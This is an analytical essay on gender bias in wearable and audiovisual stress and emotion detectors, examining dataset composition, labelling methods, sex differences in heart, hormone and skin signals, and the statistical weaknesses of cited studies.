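The invitation to the WESAD study excluded pregnant women, heavy smokers and people with mental disorders or chronic or cardiovascular disease. Illness and nicotine alter heart and skin signals, and researchers have reason to spare vulnerable people the unpleasant Trier Social Stress Test. Every later study that reuses the data inherits these exclusions. They appear repeatedly next to WESAD in the table of exclusion criteria that Vos and colleagues compiled.

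WESAD's exclusion of pregnant women can hardly explain why it has so few women, since few graduate students are pregnant at any one time. It mainly means that nobody knows how well detectors trained on WESAD work during pregnancy, when many women still wear smartwatches.

Excluding people with mental disorders probably removes more women than men. Junias and colleagues cite systematic evidence that depression is more common in women. *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings* describes a sample with a good balance of women and men, but the study excluded regular tobacco users and anyone who reported a psychiatric condition. The women in such a sample may differ from those who would most want a stress detector.

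A rule against regular medication could exclude many women from a young sample if it covers hormonal contraception. Recruiting these women and recording what they take would be more useful, because researchers could then compare them with other participants. Hormones affect some of the signals, including body temperature, but the participant descriptions by Schmidt and colleagues, Park and colleagues, and Shelke and colleagues give age and gender but not contraceptive use or menstrual cycle phase. Even with that information, WESAD's three women could not represent every phase of the cycle with and without contraception.

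Older women are also scarce in the data. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga found that where papers gave a mean age, it was almost always between 20 and 30, and that people over 50 were very rare. A detector trained on such data learns from almost no examples of women past menopause.

### Too few women, or too many stressed women

A dataset can be unbalanced in two ways that need different remedies. It can contain too few people of one gender, or a label such as "stressed" can be more common for one gender than the other.

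StressID's video part includes few women, but about 70% of each gender are labelled "stressed". DAIC-WOZ has a fairly even split of 85 women and 101 men, but a larger share of the women count as depressed (27%, compared with 19% of the men).

Having too few women in the training data can make a classifier less accurate for women, because training usually minimises the total error over all the data. Suppose a change to a classifier gets five more of SAVSD's 94 men right and four more of the 34 women wrong. Total accuracy rises, so training would push the classifier towards this change, although it helps 5% of the men and harms 12% of the women. With 64 people of each gender and the same percentages, the change would help about three men and harm about eight women. Total accuracy would then fall, and training would push the classifier away from the change.

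The second fault lets a classifier gain accuracy by guessing gender. In SAVSD, 21 of the 34 women and 45 of the 94 men have the label "stressed". Two programs that make no attempt to detect stress would score as follows:

| Program | Correct answers out of 128 | Accuracy | Sensitivity for women | Sensitivity for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "stressed" | 66 | 51.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers "stressed" for women and "not stressed" for men | 70 | 54.7% | 100% | 0% |

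The second program classifies four more people correctly, but it misses every stressed man and labels every unstressed woman as stressed. Its equal opportunity gap and equalised odds gap are therefore both 1, the largest possible value.

Real methods do little better than 54.7% accuracy on this dataset. Shelke and colleagues tested five existing methods with one, three and five labelled examples per class, and ten of the fifteen average accuracies were below 54.7%. Their own method reached 60 to 62%. The comparison is rough because they tested on only part of the dataset, where the shares may differ. Still, a classifier could match most of these results by recognising only gender.

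Guessing stress from gender doesn't help in AVD, where 20 of 35 women and 35 of 66 men are labelled "stressed", a majority in both groups. Always answering "stressed" gets 55 people right, while answering "stressed" for women and "not stressed" for men gets 51. Gender alone raises accuracy only if the most common label differs between women and men.

### Depression and the choice of measure

The same arithmetic seems reassuring for DAIC-WOZ. In this dataset, 23 of the 85 women and 19 of the 101 men are depressed, so most people of either gender are not. A program that labels everyone "not depressed" is right for 144 of 186 people, or 77%. One that labels every woman "depressed" and every man "not depressed" is right for only 105, or 56%.

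But plain accuracy is a poor measure when a condition is uncommon, so researchers often report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The program that always answers "not depressed" has a balanced accuracy of 0.50. Guessing by gender correctly identifies 23 of the 42 depressed people and 82 of the 144 others, which gives about 0.56. A developer who selects models by balanced accuracy would therefore choose the program that guesses by gender over the other.

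Real classifiers are more likely to combine gender with other evidence than to rely on it alone. Suppose a certain way of speaking is three times as common in depressed people as in others, for both women and men. In DAIC-WOZ, the overall odds of depression are 23 to 62 for women and 19 to 82 for men. For someone who speaks this way, the odds triple to 69 to 62 for a woman and 57 to 82 for a man, or probabilities of 53% and 41%. A classifier with a 50% threshold would flag the woman but not the man, although they spoke in the same way.

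Deleting the gender field from the data doesn't prevent this. Pitch reveals a good deal about a speaker's gender, and their face reveals more. Even a written transcript can contain clues. Junias and colleagues cite research on gender differences in vocabulary, grammar and interruptions.

Depression is more common in women, and a classifier that takes this into account makes fewer errors in total if the rates in its training data also hold where it is used. But they may not hold. The difference between women and men is 8 percentage points in DAIC-WOZ (95% interval −4 to +20) and 14 points in SAVSD (interval −6 to +31). Either difference could be an accident of who took part, and a classifier will learn it anyway. The men who come to a clinic may also be just as likely to be depressed as the women, in which case a lower starting estimate for men only causes missed cases. Some of the difference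 may also come from how people answer questionnaires.

### Why equal numbers are not enough

Recording equal numbers of women and men, with the same share of stressed people in each group, would remove both imbalances. But it would not correct for differences between women's and men's signals or for biased labels, and neither would more recordings of the same kind.

Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga cite research in which software was generally less accurate on women's faces, and they note that balanced data does not guarantee equal accuracy. Women's faces were on average more similar to one another than men's. Controlling for features such as beards and make-up did more to even out the results than balancing the data.

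A dataset with equal numbers of men and women may still have unequal amounts of usable data from each. The WESAD team excluded two of its 17 participants because of sensor faults. Eleven of the 32 people in K-EmoCon did not agree to the release of their video and voice recordings, so the gender balance of the released video may differ from that of the whole dataset.

A balanced dataset can also be too small to reveal anything but a very large gap between women and men. DEAP, for example, has only 16 women and 16 men. Balancing a dataset by discarding participants makes it smaller. To balance DAIC-WOZ, Junias and colleagues kept 19 each of depressed women, depressed men, non-depressed women and non-depressed men, which left 76 of 186 people. They could not do the same for ethnicity, because only three Hispanic participants had depression.

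### What papers leave out

All of these checks require data on participants' sex, which more than a quarter of the studies in the student review did not report. Papers that introduce emotion datasets report it more often. Of the 26 that Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga examined, all but one gave the shares of women and men, though none went beyond two categories. Their sample covers only laboratory recordings. Collections of images and clips from the web usually come with no information about the people in them, so nobody can check their gender balance.

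Participants may also prefer not to answer. Shelke and colleagues cite a figure of about 27.5% for those who withhold demographic information because of privacy concerns or experiences of discrimination. A paper should therefore also report how many answers are missing.

WESAD had 15 participants, three of them women. *AFairDNet*, by Chhabria, Verma and colleagues, lists the participants as 79.7% male and 20.3% female. Three out of 15 is exactly 20%, so the decimals probably come from counting windows of data. The number of women would have been more informative, since percentages can obscure how few people were recorded.

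### A model card for stress detectors

Sharma and colleagues propose reporting such details in a standard form called a model card, a short document that accompanies software and describes its data, intended use and performance. They adapted an existing template to stress detection with wearables after finding that the 34 studies in their review were too inconsistent to compare. Only one of the 34 had tried to reduce demographic bias.

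The card's dataset section covers participants' age, gender, occupation, place of residence and daily life. It also describes how the team recruited them, what bias this may have caused, and how the stress labels are distributed across demographic groups. The model section covers the split between training and test data, the decision threshold, a simple baseline, the uncertainty of the results and the performance for each group.

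For SAVSD, the entries on participants and labels could read: "128 students, mean age 19.5; 34 women and 94 men. Labelled stressed: 21 women (62%) and 45 men (48%)." A developer who read them would see two faults before training a model: the dataset has far fewer women than men, and a larger share of the women are labelled stressed.

The proposed card requires label distributions and results by group only "where applicable", so a team with poor results for women can easily omit them. It has no separate entry for exclusion rules, medication, contraception or cycle phase. It also sets no minimum number of people per group, so a team could fill in every line truthfully for a detector it had tested on three women. The review's own overview of 14 datasets lists the number of participants, their occupations, the length of the recordings and the devices, but not how many participants were women.

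## How stress and emotion are labelled

Even a complete model card gives only the number of women and men with each label, and those labels may be wrong. Protocol labels record the task a person was doing, self-reports record what the person felt, and observer labels record what other people perceived. The errors in each type of label can differ between women and men.

### Labels based on the task

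A protocol label assumes that a task stresses everyone who does it. This assumption fails more often for women, judging by cortisol. *A meta-analysis of salivary cortisol responses in the Trier Social Stress Test* cites research in which men's cortisol response to public speaking and mental arithmetic was 1.5 to 2 times that of women of the same age. In the brain-imaging experiment in *Sex-specific interaction between cortisol and striato-limbic responses to psychosocial stress*, 78% of the men but 32% of the women had a cortisol response to the same stressor. If cortisol were the true measure of stress, a protocol label would be wrong for about one in five of these men and two in three of these women.

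All the women in that experiment used oral contraceptives, which may have weakened their response. Rhudy, Lowe and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Biological sex, socioeconomic position, and stress physiology among Native Americans*, but contraception does not seem to explain it. They gave 46 men and 74 women a long version of the Trier Social Stress Test, with three speeches and 15 minutes of arithmetic. Cortisol rose in the men and fell in the women, probably because the test did not raise the women's cortisol enough to offset its normal decline during the day. The pattern was similar in the 24 women who used hormonal contraception and the 50 who did not.

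The women's heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance still rose, as the men's did, and both groups reported more negative feelings. The label "stressed" was therefore reasonable for both groups if it means arousal or distress, but not if it means a cortisol response.

The choice of task may matter too. The meta-analysis describes speeches and arithmetic as "achievement challenges", to which men's cortisol responds more strongly. If a detector detects stress less often in women during such a task, it may be missing their stress, or the task may have stressed fewer of them. Adding a different kind of stressor would help to distinguish these explanations.

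### What people report

Self-reports depend on how willing people are to admit to stress and how they interpret the scale. Suppose a man and a woman feel equally stressed, but he answers 3 out of 5 and she answers 4. If ratings of 4 and above count as stress, only she is labelled as stressed. Using each person's own average as the cut-off would correct for this, but would also hide real differences between people. A nurse overwhelmed all week and a colleague who has a quiet week could end up with the same number of "stressed" moments.

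Laboratory studies give little sign that men understate their stress. In *Impact of self-esteem and sex on stress reactions*, 80 students did mental arithmetic under time pressure. Women's and men's stress ratings afterwards did not differ significantly, although the men's hormones and brain activity responded more strongly. The men may have felt more stress than the women but understated it. Or people may not feel their cortisol level, in which case their ratings need not follow it. The results of Rhudy and colleagues fit the second explanation better, since heart rate and negative feelings rose in both men and women.

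Neither study establishes how people report stress outside the laboratory. A volunteer who has just done an obviously stressful task has little reason to hide their stress from a researcher. An employee may be less frank if a manager could see the answers, and this reluctance may differ between women and men.

Reporting an emotion also involves interpretation. For *Translating Emotions to Annotations*, Singh, Budhiraja and colleagues (2025) interviewed 37 people who had watched virtual reality videos and labelled their own emotions. The participants' perceptions, the design of the experiment and the equipment all affected what they felt and how they labelled it. The paper also cites a comparison of three kinds of labels: the emotion a task was meant to cause, the participant's own label and an observer's label. Classifiers did worst at predicting the participants' own labels, so developers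 who want higher accuracy figures have a reason to avoid self-reports. But a label that is easier to predict is not necessarily closer to what the person felt. Observers' labels may be easier to predict because observers rely on the same outward signs as the classifier.

### The same smile with a different label

Observers bring their expectations to a face. Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, tested whether people label the same expression differently in women and men. A standard coding scheme defines a happy face by two muscle movements, raised cheeks and pulled lip corners. If the labels are unbiased, then for any combination of these movements:

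P(labelled happy | movements, woman) = P(labelled happy | movements, man)

Chen and Joo detected the movements with software. They first checked it on 24,600 images coded by experts and found that it was about equally accurate for both genders. They then examined three large collections of faces from the web. Among faces with both movements, these shares had the label "happy":

| Dataset | Men | Women |
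|---|---|---|
| ExpW | 80.1% | 87.0% |
| RAF-DB | 80.8% | 90.5% |
| AffectNet, labelled by people | 77.8% | 86.0% |

For anger, the difference was reversed, with men more likely than women to get the label when the relevant muscle movements were the same. There was no comparable difference for other emotions, but some of these were too rare for a useful comparison.

People who labelled the images saw the whole face, so they may have used real cues that the two facial movements don't capture. Broader smiles among women are a less likely explanation, because gender still predicted the label after the researchers accounted for the strength of both movements.

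Two sets of laboratory photographs showed no significant difference, which Chen and Joo attribute to careful checking by experts. But the sets contain only 980 and 1,207 photographs. In the larger one, among faces with pulled lip corners but no raised cheeks, 49% of women's and 38% of men's were labelled "happy". That gap is about as large as those in the web data, but the set was too small to tell whether it was due to chance.

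A classifier can learn the bias in its training labels. Chen and Joo trained one on ExpW and tested it on laboratory photographs in which 36.3% of both the women and the men were happy. It classified 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men as happy. They then changed some of the training labels so that women and men making the same facial movements were equally likely to be labelled happy. The new classifier classified 36.6% of the women and 36.0% of the men as happy. Chen and Joo also balanced the training images at this step, so the relabelling may not account for the whole improvement.

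### Who rates the voice

The label given to a voice recording may depend on the rater's gender as well as the speaker's. Lin and colleagues cite research in which women were generally better than men at recognising emotion in a voice.

The evidence on whether a speaker's gender biases the labels is mixed. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that people rated women's recordings in RAVDESS, a set of acted speech, as more intense than men's, even when the emotion, intended intensity and sentence were the same. The women may have acted more intensely, in which case the raters were right. AI models that rated the recordings erred in the same direction, so a test that treats the human ratings as correct could understate the models' bias.

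For *Detecting gender differences in perception of emotion in crowdsourced data* (2019), Memon, Dhamyal and colleagues had 3,343 people rate the emotion in 17,600 clips from podcasts and television news. Neither women nor men rated female speakers significantly differently from male speakers. But the speakers said different things, so the raters' bias could have cancelled out a real difference in emotion between female and male speakers.

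On average, women rated speakers as sounding more pleasant, more activated and more dominant than men did. Memon and colleagues note that this difference was less significant when the speaker was a woman. This is probably because there were 13,100 clips of men and only 2,251 of women. If the difference were the same size for both groups of speakers, the test statistic would be about 2.4 times as high for the clips of men. It was about twice as high for activation and dominance.

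Chien and Lee (2023), in *Achieving Fair Speech Emotion Recognition via Perceptual Fairness*, studied how differences between raters carry over into the final labels. In many speech datasets, several people rate each clip and the most common answer becomes the label. Chien and Lee use "perceptual fairness" to mean that a classifier trained on such labels should not favour either men's or women's perception of emotion.

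Chien and Lee began with IEMOCAP, a widely used dataset of acted conversations. For each clip, they compared the male raters' shared answer and the female raters' shared answer with the final label. Their second paper, *An Investigation of Group versus Individual Fairness*, added BIIC-Podcast, a collection of podcasts in Taiwanese Mandarin. The table gives the percentage of clips where each group's answer matched the label.

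| Label | IEMOCAP, men | IEMOCAP, women | BIIC-Podcast, men | BIIC-Podcast, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 35% | 77% | 69% |
| Happiness | 92% | 81% | 74% | 88% |
| Anger | 91% | 51% | 87% | 73% |
| Sadness | 86% | 54% | 72% | 81% |

In IEMOCAP, the labels mostly follow the male raters' answers, except for frustration, where the women's answers matched the label 76% of the time and the men's only 29%. But the dataset had six raters, two men and four women, so one man's unusual rating habits would look like a pattern among men in general.

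BIIC-Podcast had 30 male and 59 female raters, and the differences between them are smaller and go in both directions. Overall, the women's answers matched the label in 70% of clips and the men's in 64%. Some of that gap could come from the voting, because women made up two thirds of the raters, and a group that casts more of the votes tends to match the resulting label more often even if everyone hears emotion the same way.

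A better test is whether raters agree more with others of their own gender. Chien and Lee measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. In BIIC-Podcast, kappa was 0.42 among all raters, 0.41 among women and 0.37 among men. If gender caused much of the disagreement, agreement should have been higher within each gender. Most of the variation therefore seems to be between individuals, and adding raters would help more than balancing a panel of six by gender.

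A model that treats female and male speakers alike may still favour the perceptions of raters of one gender. Chien and Lee's *Tutorial on Understanding and Mitigating Bias in Emotion Recognition Systems* describes an experiment on IEMOCAP in which one model was trained to treat female and male speakers alike and another to give equal weight to women's and men's perceptions. Each became fairer by its own measure but substantially less fair by the other's. Both models relied on the same six raters, so the size of this conflict may differ elsewhere.

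The choice of raters can also change the measured gender gap. In *EMOVOME*, Gómez-Zaragozá, del Amor and colleagues (2024) collected 999 real voice messages from 50 women and 50 men. Experts and non-experts labelled the messages. Models were more accurate and fairer when the team combined the expert and non-expert labels, although the recordings were the same.

### How biased labels hide a gap

Suppose a test includes 100 stressed and 100 calm people of each gender. Observers recognise stress in 90 of the stressed women but only 60 of the stressed men, and they label everyone else calm. Detector A, trained on similar labels, flags 90% of the people the observers labelled stressed and nobody else. Detector B flags 90% of the people who are actually stressed, regardless of how the observers labelled them, and nobody else.

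| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A: sensitivity by the labels | 81 of 90 (90%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Detector A: false positive rate by the labels | 0% | 0% |
| Detector A: true sensitivity | 81% | 54% |
| Detector B: sensitivity by the labels | 81 of 90 (90%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Detector B: false positive rate by the labels | 9 of 110 (8%) | 36 of 140 (26%) |
| Detector B: true sensitivity | 90% | 90% |

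Judged by the observers' labels, detector A has no gender gap, although it misses 46 stressed men and only 19 stressed women. Detector B works equally well for men and women, but by the same labels its false positive rate appears to be about three times as high for men. The men counted as false positives were stressed, but the observers missed it. A company that used this test to choose the fairer detector would choose A, although B is fairer.

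The disparate impact ratio would show that detector A flags 1.5 times as many women as men, but not whether more women were stressed. Finding that out requires labels from a different source.

### Men's emotions in text

*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check on 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a social network where people share how they feel and tag each post with a mood. The team compared these tags with the output of word lists, machine learning classifiers and large language models. They counted an error when the software rated a negatively tagged post as positive, or the reverse. Where the software could also output "neutral", they counted missed emotions separately.

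Before the analysis, the researchers registered two competing hypotheses, one predicting more errors for women and the other more for men. The errors were consistently higher for men. When the team combined the moods into positive and negative, men had significantly more reversed answers in all 18 comparisons. For individual moods, men had significantly more in 115 of 144 comparisons, and women had significantly more in none. The language models, which were not part of the registered plan, showed the same pattern.

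If software misses emotions more often in one group than another, the groups can appear to differ even when they feel the same. For example, if women and men expressed emotion equally often but software missed 20% of women's emotions and 30% of men's, women would appear to express emotion about 14% more often (0.80 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.14). Smirnov and colleagues found that this effect exceeded 10% in almost half of the combinations of model and mood.

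The team then tested whether human readers have the same difficulty. In another dataset, people had described 1,001 events in which they felt a particular emotion. The researchers removed the word for the emotion and asked five readers to identify it. The readers were wrong for 27.8% of the men's descriptions and 23.6% of the women's. The reported P value of 0.001 treats the five answers to each description as independent, which they are not. With one majority answer per description, the error rates were 23.4% and 18.2%, and the evidence of a difference was weaker (P = 0.047).

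The readers were not told the writers' gender, so their additional mistakes about men need not have come from a stereotype. The men may have described their feelings less explicitly. On TalkLife, men may also have chosen tags that fitted their posts less well, in which case some of the errors attributed to the software would come from the tags. Still, testing against the writers' own labels revealed a gap that testing against outside readers' labels could have understated.

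The study concerns written text, so it does not show that detectors using the voice, face or heart miss more stress in men. A pulse reading does not depend on how openly someone writes, but the self-reports used to train a pulse-based detector may depend on how openly people answer a questionnaire.

### If no label is the true state

Singh and colleagues describe emotion as a combination of experience, behaviour and bodily response, and point out that researchers have not agreed on what counts as the ground truth. One could object that a gender gap then has no clear meaning, because we can't tell whether a detector misses more stress in men without knowing who was really stressed.

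This objection applies to any single set of labels, but different labels go wrong for different reasons. Observers may expect women to smile, whereas expectations about a particular face can't affect a protocol label. If a detector misses more men than women when scored against each of the protocol, self-reports and observers' judgements, the gap is hard to attribute to the labels. If the gap appears with only one type of label, that type needs investigating.

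Agreement between labels is weaker evidence that they are correct when the same thing could make them all wrong. A man who has learned to hide distress may rate his distress as low and keep a straight face, so his report and the observer's label would both be wrong. Bodily measures can help here, but not if the detector uses the same ones. If both the detector and the label use heart rate, the test mainly shows that the detector can process heart-rate data.

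A tester should choose the main label before seeing the results, according to what the detector is for. If a watch offers help to people who feel stressed, their own reports matter most. If software coaches people on how they come across in a presentation, an audience's judgement is more relevant. A protocol label suits a claim about detecting responses to a particular task, provided the tester checks how many women and men responded to it.

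The tester should then repeat the comparison with at least one label from another source and report the gap between women and men for each. Suppose a watch detects 80% of women's and 79% of men's stressful periods when the protocol supplies the labels, but 80% and 65% when the labels come from self-reports. Averaging the two gaps would hide the larger one. The tester can then check whether the stressful periods that men reported and the watch missed occurred during the stressful task or at times when the protocol assumed everyone was calm.

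## Detectors that use heart, skin and brain signals

Even with correct labels, a detector can work less well for one gender, because stress may change women's and men's signals differently or the sensor may measure one group less accurately. Physiologists have compared women's and men's heartbeats in tens of thousands of people, but most tests of whether detectors work equally well for both genders involve a few dozen people.

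### The heart at rest

The review *Resting State Heart Rate Variability in Depression* describes a meta-analysis of 63,612 people, half of them women, which found that women's hearts beat faster than men's on average and vary less in rhythm overall. But the women had more variation at high frequencies, which follow the breath and reflect the calming parasympathetic branch of the nervous system, so whether women have lower heart rate variability (HRV) depends on the measure.

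The review also reports that in 24-hour recordings, men's average gap between heartbeats was 0.57 standard deviations longer than women's. Their root mean square of successive differences (RMSSD), the standard HRV measure, was only 0.18 standard deviations higher. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a random man has a longer average gap than a random woman about 66% of the time, but a higher RMSSD only about 55% of the time.

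Some of the difference in HRV may follow from heart rate. The meta-analysis *Day and night heart rate variability using 24-h ECG recordings* notes that heart rate varies less when the gaps between beats are short. So women's lower HRV does not necessarily mean that their nervous system works differently.

The sex difference in heart rate appears before adulthood. *A Meta-Analysis on Sex Differences in Resting-State Vagal Activity* pooled eight studies of 5,328 children and adolescents, in which girls' heart rate was 0.25 standard deviations higher than boys'. Adult jobs and habits therefore can't be the whole cause. But an average over many people may not hold in a particular workplace. In *Gender differences in autonomic and psychological stress responses among educators*, women reported more stress than men yet had higher heart rate variability.

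Differences at rest between women and men matter most for a detector without a personal baseline, because a calm woman's faster pulse looks a little like stress. A detector with a baseline relies on how much the signal changes under stress.

### Heart and hormones under social stress

There is much less evidence on HRV during social stress. *Development and validation of the socio-evaluative N-back task* tested 56 people on a memory task with and without social pressure. RMSSD was 3.5 milliseconds lower under pressure. The estimated difference between genders was 0.7 milliseconds and not significant, but its 95% interval runs from about 8 milliseconds in one direction to 9 in the other, so the study can't rule out a gender difference more than twice as large as the effect of stress. The analysis also compared only average HRV between genders, not whether stress lowered it more in one of them.

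Gender differences in HRV may also depend on who people are with. *The effects of everyday-life social interactions on anxiety-related autonomic responses* found slightly lower RMSSD in women, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.071). The relation between HRV and how well participants knew the other person was opposite in women and men. A gender difference measured in front of a panel of strangers may therefore shrink or reverse among colleagues.

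The difference between men and women is much clearer for cortisol. *A meta-analysis of salivary cortisol responses in the Trier Social Stress Test* pooled data from 5,171 people in 76 single-sex groups. Cortisol rose by 1.11 standard deviations in the men and by 0.54 in the women.

Most of this comparison is between men in one laboratory and women in another, because the 76 groups came from 65 articles and at most 11 of those contributed more than one group. Small studies with weak results may also have gone unpublished, and a standard correction for this cut the overall rise from 0.93 to 0.55. The paper treats the two numbers as not significantly different, although their confidence intervals don't overlap. If more studies are missing for one sex than the other, accounting for them would also change the difference between the sexes.

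Watches mostly record the fast stress system, not the hormonal one, so the smaller rise in women's cortisol does not mean that watches miss more stress in women.

### The menstrual cycle and contraceptives

Women also differ from one another in their hormonal response to stress. *The Verbal Interaction Social Threat Task* reports that the cortisol response is weaker in the follicular phase, from the start of a period to ovulation, than in the luteal phase, from ovulation to the next period. It also summarises a meta-analysis of 34 studies, in which women taking oral contraceptives had lower cortisol than other women before the Trier test and at the cortisol peak, but not during recovery. They started at the same level as men but had lower cortisol at the peak and afterwards.

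The measured difference between women and men depends partly on which women took part. For example, all the women in *Sex-specific interaction between cortisol and striato-limbic responses to psychosocial stress* used oral contraceptives, although contraceptive use seemed to make little difference in the study by Rhudy and colleagues.

The menstrual cycle could also affect a watch's personal baseline. *What Is behind Changes in Resting Heart Rate and Heart Rate Variability* analysed morning measurements from 28,175 people and examined influences including the cycle, hard training, alcohol and illness. It concluded that HRV is a sensitive but not specific marker of stress. If a woman's HRV drops somewhat in the second half of her cycle, a baseline averaged over the whole month would be too high for that half, so the watch could raise extra false alarms. A tester who knows the cycle dates can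 check this by sorting the false alarms by day of the cycle.

### Skin conductance

Electrodermal activity has received less of this kind of scrutiny. Rhudy and colleagues found that it rose in both women and men, which is reassuring, but the rise could still be larger in one group.

Whether skin conductance reacts less to stress in women matters because it may be the better signal when people move around. In *Separating Acute Psychological Stress from Physical Exertion in Biometric Signals* (Bosch, 2026), 19 people did a demanding memory task while sitting, walking and cycling, and an experimenter responded to mistakes with critical looks and noises. Skin conductance level rose with stress in all three conditions, whereas heart rate changed almost entirely with exertion. If skin conductance did react less in women, a detector for people who are moving would have little else to rely on. The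 study is too small to test this. It included 12 men, six women and one person who did not state their gender, and only 15 of the 19 had usable skin data.

### Heartbeats and brainwaves in 25 volunteers

Wriessnegger, Lorenzer and Kostoglou (2025), in *Neurocardiac signatures of acute mental stress*, looked for sex differences in finer detail. Thirteen women and 12 men did sums, first at their own pace and then with 10% less time than their average. Office noise played in the background, and the screen showed when they were wrong or too slow.

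People's hearts slowed briefly as they answered, then sped up again. The slowing began earlier and lasted longer in men. Women had larger but shorter swings in heart rate when they took longer to answer. In the EEG recordings, stress changed theta and beta activity at the front of the head in women, while in men it raised gamma activity, the fastest band, and lowered delta, the slowest.

Wriessnegger and colleagues conclude that stress monitors need sex-specific models. Their evidence for this is weak, because the study had only 25 participants and looked for correlates of stress without testing a detector. An effect that is significant in women but not in men may still be the same size in both. Suppose stress raises an EEG measure by 0.60 in women (standard error 0.28) and by 0.50 in men (standard error 0.30). Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between them is 0.10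 with a standard error of 0.41, which is no evidence that women and men differ. With several frequency bands and many electrodes, a few such contrasts will turn up by chance. Gamma activity is also hard to interpret because tense scalp and jaw muscles produce signals in the same frequency range.

### Do watches read women's hearts less accurately?

A watch's light must pass through skin and fat to reach the blood, so differences between bodies could affect the reading before any software interprets it. In *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Diverse Populations*, Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues (2026) tested four watches on 31 women and 27 men, all Hispanic adults. Participants rested, then pedalled a recumbent bicycle at changing intensity. The average error ranged from 2.5 beats per minute for the Apple Watch to 3.9 for the Fitbit Sense 2, the watch with the stress feature.

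The watches' absolute error, percentage error and tendency to read too high or too low did not differ significantly between women and men. But the watches' readings agreed significantly less with the reference heart rate for women (P = 0.004), as measured by a coefficient that is 1 when agreement is perfect.

That P value is too small because Kostrna and colleagues counted each watch on each person as a separate observation, which gave them 184 observations from at most 58 people. Body fat could also explain the result, since agreement fell as body fat rose and women have more of it on average. The coefficient also drops when the true heart rate covers a narrower range, even if the errors are the same size, and the range from rest to the target zone is narrower for a woman who starts with a faster resting pulse.

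Even if a watch measured heart rate equally well for women and men, it might not measure HRV equally well. Heart rate is an average over many beats, so small timing errors cancel out, but HRV depends on the timing of each beat. In the earlier example, the gaps between beats were 800, 840 and 780 milliseconds. If the watch detects the beat between the last two gaps 30 milliseconds late, it records 800, 870 and 750. The heart rate is still 74 beats per minute, but RMSSD rises from 51 to 98 milliseconds.

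The study is even less relevant to skin conductance, which a watch measures with electrodes instead of light. Half of the 20-minute test also took place during exercise, when the Fitbit's stress feature turns off.

### Accuracy for 21 women and 19 men

The most detailed detector results by sex come from Hemakom, Atiwiwat and Israsena (2023), in *ECG and EEG based detection and multilevel classification of stress*. Forty students in Thailand looked at a dot for five minutes, did difficult sums for five minutes, took a break and then did more sums while a recorded voice talked. The team called the first set of sums "low stress" and the second "high stress". It computed 11 features from the ECG and 136 from the EEG, and trained separate classifiers for women, for men and for everyone together. These were the best average accuracies:

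| Task | Signals | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest or low stress | ECG | 70.45% | 68.25% |
| Rest or high stress | ECG | 77.20% | 71.17% |
| Rest or either stress level | ECG | 79.81% | 73.77% |
| Rest or low stress | ECG and EEG | 91.40% | 90.08% |
| Rest or high stress | ECG and EEG | 92.70% | 87.58% |
| Rest or either stress level | ECG and EEG | 90.95% | 88.87% |
| Rest, low or high stress, single classifier | ECG and EEG | 61.62% | 61.57% |
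| Rest, low or high stress, combined classifiers | ECG and EEG | 62.60% | 71.57% |

Classifiers distinguished stress from rest more accurately for women, and three stress levels more accurately for men. The higher accuracy for men appeared only with "stacking", in which one more classifier combines the answers of the others. The best single classifiers for three levels were equally accurate for women and men (second-last row), so the reversal depended on the method as much as the task.

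The table also compares different detectors for women and men. In the third row, the women's figure comes from a nine-feature support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between rest and stress. The men's figure comes from a method that uses four features and copies the label of the most similar recording. The best model trained on everyone was 74.75% accurate on this task, but the paper doesn't report its accuracy for women and men separately. A company that sells one detector to all its customers would need those separate figures.

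With ECG, accuracy was higher for women even when both sexes were tested with the same classifier. The support vector machine was right 79.81% of the time for women and 68.60% for men. The team tried nine classifiers on each of the three ECG tasks, and accuracy was higher for women in all 27 comparisons, so the choice of classifier doesn't explain the difference. But all 27 comparisons use the same 40 students, so the difference could still be due to chance in who took part.

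The accuracies are less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. In the third row, two of every three periods are stressful, so a program that labels every period "stress" is right 67% of the time. Using ECG alone, eight of the nine classifiers for men came within two percentage points of that, so they had barely learned to detect men's stress.

### Luck and leakage in the same study

Hemakom and colleagues chose the number of features and the classifiers' settings that gave the highest accuracy on the same data they used to report accuracy. With both signals, they could choose any number of features from 1 to 146. The best result from so many attempts is partly due to luck, especially in a small sample. The stacked model for men used 103 features but had only 57 five-minute periods to learn from, while the one for women used 16 features.

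Information may also have leaked between the training and test data. The paper describes dividing the 40 people into ten sets and testing on each set in turn, but the software appears to have divided the periods instead. In the first task each woman contributed two periods, so a set of two or three women would contain four or six periods. The highest accuracy listed for women, 73.50%, cannot be an average over ten such sets. It can be an average over sets of four and five periods, but a set of five must include at least one woman whose other period is in the training data.

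In this design, leakage could lower the accuracy as well as raise it. If a man's two stressful periods are most similar to each other, and his rest period is most similar to one of them, copying the label of the most similar period gets both stressful periods right and the rest period wrong, which is again 67%. Either way, the figures do not come from a clean test on new people.

Even without these problems, the sample would be too small to show whether either gap is real. If all the periods were independent, the 95% interval for the women's 6-point lead with ECG would run from about a 9-point lead for men to a 21-point lead for women. The interval for the men's 9-point lead with the stacked model would run from an 8-point lead for women to a 26-point lead for men. Detecting a true gap of 6 points with 80% power would take about 760 independent periods from each sex. The study had 63 from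 women and 57 from men.

### The Apple Watch pilot

Velmovitsky, Alencar and colleagues (2022), in *Using apple watch ECG data for heart rate variability monitoring*, collected data in daily life rather than in a laboratory. For two weeks, 24 women and nine men answered a short stress questionnaire about six times a day and then recorded a 30-second ECG by touching the watch's crown. The team trained two types of classifier separately for women and men, including random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees.

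| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest: sensitivity | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Random forest: specificity | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Random forest: accuracy | 55% | 63% |
| Support vector machine: sensitivity | 0.47 | 0.53 |
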